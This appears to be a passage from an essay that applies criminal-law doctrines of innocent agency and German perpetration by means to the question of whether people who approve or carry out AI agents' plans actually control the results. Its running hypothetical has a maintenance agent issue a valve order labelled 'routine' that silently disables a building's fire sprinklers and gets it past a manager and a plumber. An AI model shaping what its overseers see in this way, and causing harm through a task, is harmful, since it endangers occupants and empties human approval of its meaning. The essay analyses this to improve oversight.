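# When human participation in AI-directed action counts as real control

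## The question, and the legal ideas needed to ask it

When people help carry out an AI system's plan, they may have a great deal of control over the result or almost none. Some understand the plan and could stop it, while others only do physical tasks or sign documents. Criminal courts have long faced a similar problem in offences where the person who did the physical act was someone else's instrument, and they developed tests to distinguish the author of an act from the instrument. Those tests offer a way to judge human participation in AI-directed work, but they need to be used with some caution because courts developed them to decide guilt.

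Suppose a company that manages office buildings puts an AI agent in charge of maintenance. The agent reads the meters, schedules repairs, sends out work orders and is expected to keep costs down. It calculates that closing a certain valve in one basement would save money, and it drafts a work order. Company rules require a manager's consent, so a ticket labelled "routine" appears on a manager's screen. Neither the ticket nor the work order mentions the fire sprinklers, which are fed by the same pipe. The manager clicks "approve", and a plumber closes the valve, which cuts off water to the sprinklers.

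Did either of these people control what happened? Both were necessary in a plain sense. The order would have stopped if the manager had refused, and the valve would have stayed open if the plumber had refused, at least until the company sent someone else. But neither of them chose to leave a building without fire protection, or knew that they were doing so. The plumber certainly controlled the valve, but it is much less clear that either person controlled the loss of the sprinklers.

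### AI agents and the people around them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions, with limited human supervision. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the example that an agent, unlike earlier systems, will not only name the best train from Paris to London but also book the ticket. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines an agent more mechanically, as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. The maintenance agent's tool is the work-order system, which it uses to reach the plumber.

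Words like "pursue" and "order" are shorthand here for computational processes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, uses such words the same way, without attributing human-like intentions or consciousness to the software. The valve example does not depend on the software having either.

An approval step is a point at which a system must stop until an approver says yes. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two ways to create one. The designers can specify in advance that certain actions need review, and the software then enforces the stop. Or the agent can ask for human input when it is uncertain, and another component then decides whether the request reaches a person. The building company uses a fixed rule, which is safer for this kind of mistake because an agent that has overlooked the sprinklers is not uncertain about them and so will not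 ask for input.

Fixed rules still depend on someone sorting actions by risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that low-risk reading of data should go ahead with logging, while actions such as payments, deletions and external messages should need fresh approval from the owner. A work order for a valve is awkward to classify this way because it is a few lines of text in a database with physical consequences for the plumbing. If the AI agent labelled the order "routine", the system under review also influenced how closely the manager would look.

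Three human roles need separate names. An executor carries out a step that an AI system has planned, as the plumber did. An approver is a person whose consent the system needs before a plan or action goes ahead, as the manager was. A supervisor has a wider job, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes using Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, a theory that comes from research on how people work with automated machinery. Sheridan's supervisor plans what the system is to do and how, teaches it the plan, monitors the work, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result how to do better next time. The manager who clicks on a ticket does much less than this, since the click can stop only one order, at one moment, based on what the ticket shows.

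The phrase "human in the loop" tends to hide these differences. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person may set the goal, approve the plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of actions or inspect the finished product, and sees different information in each position. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details. "Reduce water costs in this building" was a good plan, and the error was in the choice of valve. Timing also matters. If the building had had a motorised valve and the agent had closed it before posting the ticket, the manager's click might have come too late to prevent anything. If an action is irreversible, the paper classes a request made afterwards as notification rather than control.

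People who work with agents seem to move from approving each action towards something closer to supervising. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although an interruption only shows that the user was paying attention at that moment. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which is roughly what the maintenance agent needed from somebody who knew the pipes.

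An approval step does not have to involve a person. Anthropic also offers an "auto mode" in which other AI models determine whether an action may proceed, so that step has no approver in the sense used here.

This has become a practical question because the amount of work agents do has grown quickly. In a 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Its earlier study also examined nearly a million tool actions by customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, but the share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic cannot see reviews that happen later in customers' own systems. They also measure only the presence of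 a person, which the valve example has twice.

Executors who take physical jobs from AI agents are a newer and smaller group. RentAHuman, an online marketplace, tells visitors that AI agents can hire people in the real world, and in December 2026 it advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Agents seem to do only a modest amount of hiring. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) cites an analysis of 779 listings on the site by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT. Of those listings, 676 carried the label "human" and only 72 came from a poster labelled as an agent or bot. Nobody can check those labels from the public data.

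### The act, the mental element and the parties to a crime

Most serious crimes have two parts, an act and a mental element. The mental element, called mens rea, may be intention, knowledge or recklessness, depending on the offence. *Participating in Crime* (2007), a report by the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, divides the act, or external side of an offence, into conduct, the circumstances in which it takes place, and its consequences.

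In the valve example, the conduct is turning the valve until it shuts. The relevant circumstance is that the pipe also supplies the sprinklers, and the consequence is a building without fire protection, or an injured person if a fire breaks out that night. The plumber intended the conduct and knew nothing of the circumstance. The Commission acknowledges an objection from the legal theorist R. A. Duff, who argued that the line between conduct and circumstance shifts with the description of the act. The sprinklers are a circumstance if the plumber's act is described as "closing a valve", but part of the act if it is described as "cutting off the sprinklers". The Commission kept the division anyway, as a useful construct. Duff's point matters for questions of control because a person can have full control of an act under one description and none under another.

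When several people take part in a crime, English law distinguishes principals from accessories. In *R v Jogee*, a UK Supreme Court judgment, Hughes and Toulson (2016) describe the principal as the actual perpetrator, even if that person's role is subordinate to others'. An accessory is someone who assists or encourages the crime. Both are guilty of the same offence. In a bank robbery, for example, the accessory who keeps guard outside is as guilty as the principal who goes in with the shotgun. If closing the valve were a crime and the plumber had the necessary mental element, the plumber would be the principal despite being at the bottom of the chain of command.

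An accessory needs a mental element too. Hughes and Toulson state it as an intention to assist or encourage the crime, which requires knowledge of any existing facts that make the conduct criminal. The manager's click plainly helped the order along, but a manager who does not know that the pipe feeds the sprinklers does not know the fact that matters most. The manager may still have been careless, which is enough for some offences.

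The scheme of principals and accessories leaves a gap. An accessory's guilt derives from the principal's, so if nobody committed the crime, nobody can be an accessory to it. The Law Commission lists the situations in which this produces bad results. The person who performs the act may be a child under ten or legally insane, and so not criminally responsible. They may lack the mental element, usually because they do not know some crucial fact. Or they may have a complete defence, such as having acted under a threat of death or serious injury.

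Suppose someone asks a friend to fetch an item from a neighbour's house and lies that the neighbour has agreed. The friend believes the lie and so commits no burglary. If accessory liability were the only route, the liar could not be guilty of burglary either, and would face at most a lesser charge of encouraging it. That is hard to accept, because the liar planned it and got what they wanted. Courts needed a third category, for a person who performs the act as somebody else's tool. Common-law courts call that person an innocent agent and convict the user as a principal. German lawyers reach similar results and call this perpetration by means.

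Two of these terms can be confusing. An innocent agent is a human being, unlike an AI agent, which is software. In the valve example, the AI agent does the planning, and the plumber may be the innocent agent. In criminal law, the principal is whoever commits the offence, but writers on AI oversight, including Baum and colleagues, also use "principal" for the person who delegates work to an AI agent.

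### Blame and control

Criminal law separates two questions about the manager and the plumber: whether either is to blame for the loss of the sprinklers, and whether either was in a position to control whether it happened. People often treat these as the same question, since blaming someone for what they could not affect seems unfair.

In an example from the Law Commission, a man has decided to kill someone with his own kitchen knife. An acquaintance who also wants the victim dead gives him an identical knife, and he uses that one. The acquaintance is guilty of murder, although the victim would have died anyway. As Hughes and Toulson state the general rule, once the prosecution has proved assistance or encouragement, it need not prove that this had a positive effect on the outcome. An accessory can therefore carry full blame with no control over the result. Conversely, an engineer who knowingly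 shuts off the sprinklers for an hour because a burst pipe is flooding the electrical room has complete control and quite possibly deserves thanks.

Power that a person has but does not use falls somewhere between these. English courts have sometimes treated a person as an accessory for failing to exercise a right to control someone else, as with the supervisor of a learner driver. The Law Commission thought the limits of this rule unclear and doubted whether it amounted to a general principle. The rule is clearly relevant to managers who approve tickets, because they have a right to refuse. But having that right does not settle the question of control, which also depends on whether they can use it in practice with the information and time they have.

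Writing on AI and responsibility tends to move between the two questions. Krook attributes the "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004, to a lack of control: the developer and the user cannot predict what an autonomous system will do, so it is hard to hold either responsible. Baum and colleagues would close the gap by assigning responsibility. In their view, the person who sets the rules for an AI agent must answer for what it does, even without fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This has considerable merit and might well encourage more care in setting the rules. But making someone answerable does not by itself give them control. The building company could make every manager contractually answerable for the consequences of each ticket they approve, but if the tickets stayed the same, the next manager would approve the same order.

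A doctrine about blame helps with the question of control because, to decide whether someone was a mere tool, courts had to ask whether that person understood the situation, had the capacity to judge it, and was free to refuse. An engineer with no interest in guilt would want to know the same things about the manager and the plumber before relying on them as a safeguard. The questions concern the person who acts, so they apply whoever or whatever did the planning. No court can convict the maintenance agent, which, as Krook notes of AI agents generally, has neither legal personhood nor a guilty mind in the eyes of the law, but we can still ask what the plumber knew.

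Criminal law is a limited guide to control. A criminal court judges one past event and must find the defendant guilty or not guilty, but control comes in degrees, and an approver may face the same kind of decision many times a day. Courts also stretch doctrine when they want to convict someone who has behaved badly. The Law Commission describes judges extending the notion of "procuring" a crime so that people who had used lies or threats would not escape liability merely because the person they used was innocent. A conviction is therefore weak evidence of who controlled an event. The court's findings about what each person knew and could have done are usually better evidence.

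## How the common law treats an innocent agent's act as someone else's

Innocent agency fills the gap in accessory liability by treating one person's act as the act of someone else who intentionally brought it about. In *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), the High Court of Australia quoted with approval a 1972 Law Commission description to that effect.

English judges once also had a procedural reason to want such a rule. Alldridge (1990), in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency*, notes that prosecutors at first could not indict an accessory until a court had convicted the principal, a requirement Parliament did not finally abolish until 1826. In the early cases, judges therefore had to either convict the planner as a principal or let the planner go, which gave them a strong incentive to find that the person in the middle was a mere tool.

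### What the planner must intend and do

The standard example is *R v Michael* (1840). A mother who wanted her baby dead had placed it with a nurse. She gave the nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and said it was medicine for the baby. The nurse thought the baby did not need any and put the bottle away. Later the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder.

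The planner must have the mental element of the offence, here an intention to kill. The court then combines the planner's state of mind with the agent's conduct. The mother was therefore guilty of murder even though the boy was innocent.

Courts have been less willing to combine carelessness with another person's act. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor gave careless directions to the driver, who followed them with all proper care. Neither man had both driven the bus and been at fault, and the court acquitted the conductor of aiding a driving offence. Glanville Williams, a leading English scholar of criminal law, confined innocent agency to crimes that the planner intends. Alldridge saw no reason to exclude crimes such as reckless damage.

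The planner must also "procure" the agent's conduct. In *Innocent agency*, part of its official guide to the federal Criminal Code, Australia's Attorney-General's Department explains that procuring means intentionally causing the conduct, which is more than helping or encouraging it. In the guide's example, a passenger who gets a driver drunk only aids and abets the drunk driving if the driver knows what is in the glass. If the passenger adds the alcohol secretly and the driver does not realise they are drunk, the passenger procures the offence.

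The agent need not have agreed on anything with the planner or know that there is a plan. In *R v Butt* (1884), a man gave false information to his employer's bookkeeper, who entered it in the books in good faith. The court convicted the man of falsifying the accounts as a principal, although the bookkeeper had made the entry.

Some of the doctrine's best-known cases do not fit this requirement well. In *Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s, Saunders put poison in an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate only a little and gave the rest to their child, who died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder. Williams described the wife as his innocent agent. But Saunders had given her the apple to eat herself, and did nothing to get her to feed it to the child. Nor did the mother in *Michael* get the nurse's son to do anything. It seems more accurate to say that each of them handed over poison,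 intending to kill, and that the poison killed someone.

The nurse in *Michael* was the one person in a position to decide whether the baby took the drug. She decided against it for sensible reasons, and in effect refused to carry out the mother's plan. But she thought she was refusing an unnecessary medicine, so she kept the bottle, and the baby died anyway. If she had known what the mother intended, she would presumably have got rid of the bottle.

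A court can attribute all of an act to the planner or only part of it. In *Victor Ray McAlevy v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (2004), the Court of Appeals of Virginia considered the case of a man who offered to sell his former employer, Daniel Swain, some farm equipment that belonged to a relative. Swain inspected it, agreed to a price of about $400 and paid. McAlevy was away when Swain wanted to collect the equipment, so Swain took it himself. Larceny requires the thief to carry the goods away. McAlevy had not moved anything, but the court attributed Swain's carrying to him.

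Most American courts that have considered the point agree. A Louisiana court disagreed in 1942, because the buyer had acted on his own account, not as anyone's representative. That objection has some force. Swain chose the items and took them for his own benefit, which is not how we usually think of a tool. But while he had full control over which equipment left the farm, he had none over whether the removal was a theft, because that depended on a fact McAlevy had lied to him about.

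### What makes the agent innocent

Gibbs J, one of the judges in *White v Ridley* (1978), described two groups of innocent agents. Some lack criminal responsibility because they are insane or too young to know what they are doing. Others are of sound mind but do not know the true facts and believe their actions are lawful.

The older English cases mostly involve agents who were ignorant of the facts or were children. In an unnamed case of 1665, a woman gave one of her daughters a poisonous powder as a cold remedy for her estranged husband, and another daughter gave it to him. Although the powder had passed through two people who didn't know it was poison, the court convicted the woman as a principal and found the daughters "in no fault".

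There is less case law on using an insane person as an innocent agent than the textbooks suggest. Alldridge found that writers cite only one English case from before the twentieth century, *R v Tyler and Price* (1838), in which an insane man leading a mob killed a constable. Alldridge thinks the court convicted his followers because the law of the time treated anyone who joined such a group with criminal intent as a principal. On that reading, the court did not need to decide that the man was his followers' instrument, a description that fits poorly because he was leading them.

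Duress is the most disputed ground for treating an agent as innocent. The Australian guide treats someone who collects goods under threat the same as someone who collects them in ignorance. *Accomplices, Principals and Causation* (Lanham, 1980) describes *State v Dowell*, an American case from 1890 in which a husband forced another man at gunpoint to try to rape his wife. The majority held the husband guilty of attempting the crime through an innocent agent. English judges have been more hesitant. In *R v Bourne* (1952), a husband had forced his wife to commit a sexual offence, and the court convicted him of aiding and abetting her without calling her his agent. Counsel in *R v Howe* (1987) argued that a person who threatens another acts through an innocent agent, but according to Alldridge no judge in the House of Lords adopted the argument.

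The hesitation is understandable. Unlike the daughters with the powder, who never faced a decision about poison, a person under threat may know exactly what is happening and be able to judge it. They still have a decision to make, even if nobody should have to face it, and some people refuse.

### Cogan and Leak

The Court of Appeal decided *R v Cogan and Leak* in 1975, although lawyers usually cite the 1976 report. Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have intercourse with Leak's wife. Cogan wrongly believed that she consented.

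Prosecutors charged Cogan with rape and a jury convicted him, so Krook is wrong to say, in a paper on AI and criminal law, that Cogan was not charged. The case summary *Regina v Cogan and Another* records that both men appealed, and Lanham confirms that the court quashed Cogan's conviction. The House of Lords had recently held that an honest belief in consent was a defence even if it was unreasonable, a rule that Parliament changed in 2003.

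Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting stood. The judges said he had persuaded Cogan to "use his body as the instrument for the necessary physical act". They added that prosecutors could have charged Leak as a principal acting through an innocent agent. The suggestion was bold because a husband living with his wife could not then legally commit rape by having intercourse with her himself. The judges reasoned that the law presumed a wife's consent to her husband, but not to a friend he had sent.

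Alldridge objects that such a charge would have had to state that Leak had intercourse with his wife without her consent. Leak had not done so, and it would not have been a crime if he had. Alldridge would instead convict Leak as an accessory, because the wife had been raped and Cogan's mistake was a personal excuse that did not make the act less wrongful. Lanham finds three grounds in the judgment (causation, innocent agency, and aiding and abetting), which suggests that the judges were more certain of the result than of its legal basis.

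Whatever the right route, an agent can be "innocent" in this narrow sense and still be at fault. Cogan's belief was unreasonable, and he could have learned the truth from the woman herself. So people can become someone else's instrument through their own failure to check. People who say they did not know may be acquitted, but they are also admitting that they did not control the thing that mattered.

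### Planners who lose control of their agents

The question in *White v Ridley* was whether an innocent agent's act still counts as the planner's after the planner tries to call it off. Kirby J recounts the facts in *Pinkstone*. A man consigned a box from Singapore to Australia with an airline that did not know it contained cannabis. When he reached Australia himself, he suspected surveillance and tried unsuccessfully to stop the box from leaving Singapore. For the majority, the deciding issue was whether he had done everything reasonably necessary to prevent the importation. His conviction stood, and the airline's act of bringing in the cannabis counted as his.

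At that stage the smuggler could no longer stop the box, and the people who still could were unaware of the cannabis. The court could still say who had committed the crime, but it would be hard to name anyone who controlled it. Stephen J also suggested that "instrument" is a better word than "agent", because in private law an agent has authority to act for another, and the airline had no such relationship with the smuggler.

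In *Pinkstone*, by contrast, the person in the middle knew too much to be an innocent agent. In October 1999 Pinkstone handed a box containing methylamphetamine to the airline Ansett in Sydney, addressed to a recipient in Perth. Police were waiting there and, with the airline's agreement, an officer in an Ansett uniform followed the usual procedures at the cargo counter and gave the box to the man who came for it.

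McHugh and Gummow JJ attributed the airline's carriage of the drug to Pinkstone, but not the officer's act of handing it over. Kirby J dissented on the outcome but agreed with them about the officer. Gleeson CJ and Heydon J were less sure about the officer, because the police had arguably only decided not to interrupt the airline's ordinary delivery. The court upheld the conviction because, under the statute, sending the drug was enough to count as supplying it.

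The officer did what an airline clerk would have done at the counter, and Pinkstone got the delivery he wanted. Someone in the queue would have seen no difference between the officer and a clerk who knew nothing, but the officer was carrying out a police operation and believed that the box contained drugs.

### Statutory versions

Section 11.3 of Australia's federal Criminal Code requires the defendant to have the relevant mental element for each physical element of the offence. The defendant must also procure conduct by another person that, alone or together with the defendant's own conduct, would have been an offence if the defendant had engaged in it.

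The Australian section is headed "Innocent agency", but the Attorney-General's Department says that prosecutors need not prove that the agent was innocent. It is enough to prove that the defendant procured the conduct. The section overlaps with the ordinary law of complicity, and it helps when nobody can establish the guilt of the person who performed the act. The common law, as McHugh and Gummow JJ stated it in *Pinkstone*, is stricter. If the supposed instrument is conscious of guilt, that person may be the perpetrator and the planner an accessory. The Australian section is convenient for prosecutors, but a conviction under it is very little evidence of whether the person who performed the act was a dupe or a willing partner.

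The American Law Institute wrote the Model Penal Code as a template for state legislatures. Section 2.06(2)(a) makes people accountable for another's conduct if they have the culpability the offence requires and cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in it. The US federal statute 18 USC 2(b) punishes as a principal anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if "directly performed by him or another".

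| Provision | Planner's mental element | Link to the act | Must the agent be innocent? | Can a planner be liable who could not commit the offence personally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 11.3 | The one required for each physical element | Procures | No | No |
| Model Penal Code, section 2.06(2)(a) | The culpability sufficient for the offence | Causes | Yes, or "irresponsible" | Usually, under section 2.06(5) |
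| 18 USC 2(b) | Wilfulness | Causes | The text does not require it | Yes, through the words "or another" |

The last column matters for offences that only certain people can commit. The Australian guide gives the example of an outsider who threatens a federal official into abusing public office. The outsider is not liable under section 11.3, because the same conduct by a non-official would not be that offence. For the same reason, the guide says, the section implicitly rejects the suggestion in *Cogan and Leak* that a husband could be a principal. The words "or another" in the American federal statute avoid this problem, because it is enough that the act would be an offence if an official performed it.

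### Free, deliberate and informed acts

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the best-known theory behind these rules in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They thought we treat human decisions differently from other events, both in ordinary life and in law. If someone leaves a fire burning and an ordinary wind spreads it, that person caused the damage. If a stranger deliberately uses the fire to burn down a house, we normally say the stranger did it. On their view, the first person does not cause what follows from a second person's free, deliberate and informed act.

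Sanford Kadish, an American criminal law scholar, developed this into an account of complicity in 1985. In Alldridge's summary, Kadish held that a voluntary act breaks the chain of causation if the person acts autonomously and is aware of all the relevant facts. Otherwise, many accomplices would count as perpetrators. The law therefore needs rules on complicity for people who influence the free choices of others, and rules on innocent agency for people who use others whose acts are not free choices in the relevant sense.

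The House of Lords applied the idea in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy had supplied heroin to a friend, who injected himself and died. Asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter in such a case, the judges answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." In *Vaux's Case*, from the 1590s, Vaux gave a man poison and told him it was a fertility potion. The man drank it alone, and the court held that Vaux had murdered him. Both victims took the substance with their own hands, but only Kennedy's friend knew what it was.

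It is less obvious how much a person has to know to be "informed". The Court of Appeal had to decide this in a murder case, *Benjamin Field and The King* (2026). Peter Farquhar died in October 2015, probably from a combination of whisky and Dalmane, a prescribed sedative. The prosecution said Benjamin Field had given him the whisky, intending him to die. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and did so voluntarily, but he did not know what Field intended.

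According to the full judgment, *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the trial judge told the jury that giving the drink could be a cause of death unless Farquhar knew it "was intended to cause his death". The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021 on similar reasoning. In an extract in the *Archbold Review* (2021), the judges compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer led into danger by someone pretending to care about his safety. They said that Field's hidden purpose had "changed the nature of the act".

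In April 2026 a new panel disagreed, holding that Field's secret intention did not change the act of drinking whisky and did not by itself make Farquhar's decision uninformed. The court quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. The Supreme Court then unanimously rejected the prosecution's appeal, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*.

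There was no direct evidence of how Farquhar came to take the sedative, Dalmane, and Field may have given it to him secretly. If so, Farquhar was informed about the whisky but not about the Dalmane he took the same evening. A person's knowledge therefore has to be assessed for each act.

The 2026 approach makes good sense for deciding guilt, because otherwise any hidden motive could turn a competent adult into an innocent agent. It is less satisfactory as a test of control. Farquhar would very probably have stopped drinking if he had known what Field wanted. Similarly, a manager who knows that a valve feeds the sprinklers, but not why the plan requires closing it, may count as "informed" by this standard. Knowing the reason could still change the manager's decision, especially if it revealed the plan's next step.

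"Free" is just as hard to define. *Distinguishing capacity and autonomy*, on the site Mental Capacity Law and Policy, quotes the Court of Appeal in *R v Rebelo*, a case about a woman who died after taking slimming pills the defendant had sold. The trial judge had told the jury that a lack of mental capacity was enough to show her decision was not autonomous. The appeal judges called this a misdirection, because "capacity is not the same as autonomy". A finding about someone's general ability to make decisions does not settle whether a particular decision was free.

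### Is innocent agency only causation?

If the test is whether the agent's act was free, deliberate and informed, the doctrine of innocent agency may just restate the rules of causation. Alldridge thinks the doctrine is unnecessary, and his argument depends on distinguishing crimes that consist in causing a result, such as murder, from those that consist in performing a particular kind of act, such as theft.

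Alldridge says causation is enough for murder. The mother in *Michael* handed over laudanum with intent to kill, and the baby died of it. There is no need to pretend that she fed it to the baby herself. A postman who unknowingly delivers a letter bomb is a means by which the sender kills, as a gun would be.

Theft is harder, as Alldridge shows with Fagin from *Oliver Twist*, who sends out children under the age of criminal responsibility to steal handkerchiefs. On the usual view, Fagin commits theft whenever a boy takes one. Alldridge replies that Fagin procured thefts and handled stolen goods, but did not steal. Calling him a thief violates the principle of legality, under which courts may punish people only for what a specific law prohibits. Timing is also a problem, because Fagin might have been asleep when the boy took the handkerchief. Alldridge would convict him as an accessory to the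 boy's wrongful act, whether or not a court could convict the boy.

Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, replied that the doctrine makes the instigator a perpetrator, not an accessory to something that was not a crime. He thought courts should use it only where they can regard the agent's act as the instigator's own. Ordinary causation can help in other cases, so there is no need to choose between the two. Alldridge (1992), in *Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation*, disagreed, arguing that although English procedure allows prosecutors to charge an accessory as if they were a perpetrator, somebody must still have committed the crime. He also thought that a draft criminal code for England and Wales, which would have extended the doctrine, stretched words far beyond their natural meaning.

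Lanham's examples support the view that causation covers cases that innocent agency does not. In *Wilson v State* (1934), bank robbers forced a teller to go with them as a shield, and the town marshal accidentally killed the teller while shooting at the robbers. An Arkansas court held one of the robbers guilty of murder. Lanham considers it unnatural to call the robbers' opponent their agent, although Virginia's courts later applied that label to police officers in *Bailey v Commonwealth*.

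Alldridge seems to be right about the poisonings. Nobody procured the final act in *Saunders and Archer* or *Michael*, and causation easily explains those convictions. Williams's position is more attractive for a case like *McAlevy*, where the crime is carrying goods away and it would be odd to call the man behind the scheme only an accessory to his customer.

The causal version is easier to use for judging control because we can examine whether a plumber's act was free, deliberate and informed without first finding a planner who has a guilty mind, or any mind. The attribution version requires a guilty planner to whom the act can be attributed.

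### Partial knowledge, suspicion and wilful blindness

Intermediaries often know part of the plan. Alldridge discusses "semi-innocent" agents, who are guilty of something, but of less than the planner. In *R v Richards* (1973), a woman got two men to beat up her husband, and they did him less harm than she had intended. The trial court convicted them of malicious wounding and her of a more serious offence, wounding with intent to cause grievous bodily harm. The Court of Appeal reduced her conviction to match theirs, but the House of Lords later disapproved of that decision in *Howe*. So a person can knowingly take part in one crime while someone else uses them to commit a worse one. A plumber, for example, might know that closing a valve will cut off the tenants' hot water but not that it will also disable the sprinklers.

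Whether someone who only suspects a crime can be an innocent agent depends on the offence. If the offence requires knowledge, a person who has a passing doubt and carries on lacks the required mental element and can still be an innocent agent. If recklessness is enough, the same person may be guilty in their own right for consciously taking an unreasonable risk.

Courts treat suspicion as knowledge when a person deliberately avoids confirming it, which is called wilful blindness. Wilson, in *The Doctrine of Wilful Blindness*, traces the idea to forgery cases of the early nineteenth century and notes that direct evidence of what a defendant knew is usually unavailable. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the concept from criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that the person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to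 avoid learning of it. Where an offence requires knowledge of that fact, a courier who meets this test is a principal rather than an innocent agent, and the person who sent the package is an accessory.

Suppose the pipe in the basement is painted red, as sprinkler pipes often are. A plumber who fails to notice the colour is careless but does not know about the sprinklers, much as Cogan did not know the truth. A second plumber notices the colour, briefly wonders about it and closes the valve. A third thinks the pipe very probably feeds the sprinklers, but he wants to finish the job and get paid, so he switches off his phone to prevent anyone from telling him.

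Only the plumber who switches off his phone meets the legal test for an offence that requires knowledge. But the plumber who wonders about the colour can already do something useful if somebody at the office can answer his question and he can wait for the answer before closing the valve.

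## Perpetration by means: three ways of controlling another person's act

At common law, a plumber who closes the valve while deliberately avoiding the truth about it may be a principal, in which case he is not an innocent agent. German courts start by asking who controlled the course of events, and they have sometimes found that a person was guilty of a crime and was also the instrument someone else used to commit it.

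Section 25(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who commits an offence "themselves or through another". Koch (2008), in *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB*, notes that the Code deliberately leaves open when someone acts through another, so courts and scholars have had to work it out. They call the one who acts through another the "person behind" and the one who performs the act the "person in front".

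### Control over the act

The German criminal law scholar Claus Roxin gave the most influential answer. He held that perpetrators are the people who control the act (*Tatherrschaft*), whether by performing it themselves, sharing the work with others as equals, or controlling the person who performs it.

German courts had earlier asked whether a defendant wanted the crime as his own or only wanted to help with someone else's. Under that test, a man who killed with his own hands could count as a helper. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, reached that conclusion about Stashinsky, a Soviet agent who had killed in West Germany on orders from Moscow. Roxin's test is based on the real power each participant had over what happened, which is much closer to what we want to know about the manager and the plumber.

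To be convicted, the person behind must also intend the offence and know the facts that give them control. They must be someone who could commit the offence personally, as section 11.3 of Australia's Criminal Code also requires. In Koch's example, a man who threatens to kill a judge unless the judge gives a false verdict is therefore only an instigator, meaning someone who gets another person to commit a crime.

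Roxin identified three ways to control another person's act: through error, through coercion and through an organisation.

### Control through error

In Koch's basic example, a doctor hands a nurse a syringe, says it contains a harmless painkiller, and tells her to inject a patient. The syringe actually contains a lethal poison. The nurse does not intend to kill anyone, and the doctor commits the killing through her. He has control because he knows what the injection will do and she does not.

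A person can even be used as an instrument against themselves. In the Sirius case, which the Federal Court decided in 1983, a man told a gullible woman that he came from Sirius and that she could reach a higher form of existence by leaving her body. He said that a new body, an artist's, was waiting for her in a hotel on Lake Geneva. He also told her she would need money in her new life and advised her to take out life insurance naming him as the beneficiary. On his instructions, she got into a full bath and dropped a running hairdryer into the water, but a fault prevented a fatal shock.

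Suicide is not a crime in Germany, so she committed no crime that he could have instigated. The court held him guilty of attempted murder, committed through the woman. She did not understand that she was about to end her life, because she expected to go on living in another body.

Koch contrasts this with an invented case. A doctor who is having an affair with a patient's wife falsely tells the patient that he has incurable cancer and will soon die in agony. As the doctor hoped, the patient kills himself. Some scholars would convict the doctor of homicide because the deception made the decision involuntary. Koch disagrees, because the patient knew he was killing himself and was wrong only about his reasons. Koch adds that a fatal diagnosis does not normally lead to suicide, so the doctor did not control what followed.

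The point about what normally follows seems more useful for judging control. The nurse will almost certainly give the injection because that is her job, while the husband might have done many other things. The lie to the nurse therefore gives the liar much more power. A work order marked "routine" is more like the syringe case than the diagnosis case, since plumbers nearly always carry out such orders.

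People can also be wrong about the law. Koch imagines a criminal law professor who cannot mark exam papers because of a noisy child next door. The professor tells the child's father that parents still have a legal right to beat their children, which he knows is false, and the father beats the child. The father knows what he is physically doing, but he has good reason to trust the professor about the law. German law excuses such a mistake if the person could not have avoided it, so the father goes unpunished and the professor commits the assault through him.

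Koch also puts the use of children and people with serious mental illness under this heading. Most German scholars treat anyone under 14 as the instrument of whoever uses them, while a minority would ask whether the particular child understood that the act was wrong. Koch prefers the fixed age because it makes the law more certain. In his example, a headmaster gives an eleven-year-old her test back with the answers and tells her to correct it so that he can raise her grade. But many eleven-year-olds would know that this was cheating. To find out whether the girl could act as a check on the headmaster, we would have to ask, as the minority does, whether she understood that it was wrong.

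### Control through coercion

If one man forces another at gunpoint to throw a stone through a window, German law excuses the thrower because he has no other way to avert an immediate danger to his life. The gunman commits the damage through him. German courts have settled this question, on which English judges have hesitated.

Most German scholars treat a person who pressures someone into a crime as a perpetrator only if the pressure legally excuses the one who commits it. In another of Koch's examples, a man threatens to leave his lover unless she kills her husband, and she does it. Her fear of being left does not excuse the killing, so she is guilty of the homicide and he is only her instigator. Some scholars object that the man may have had her entirely in his power even though the law expected her to refuse. Koch replies that the legislature has fixed the point at which a person stops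 being free, and that any other line would be hard to apply.

The same line produces an odd result in the workplace. A master butcher forces his apprentice at knifepoint to eat a piece of uncleaned intestine, which makes the apprentice sick. The butcher commits bodily harm through the apprentice himself. Koch says that if the butcher had only threatened to dismiss the apprentice, he would be guilty of coercion but not of bodily harm. In practice, though, many people will do things they think are wrong in order to keep a job.

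### The Cat King case

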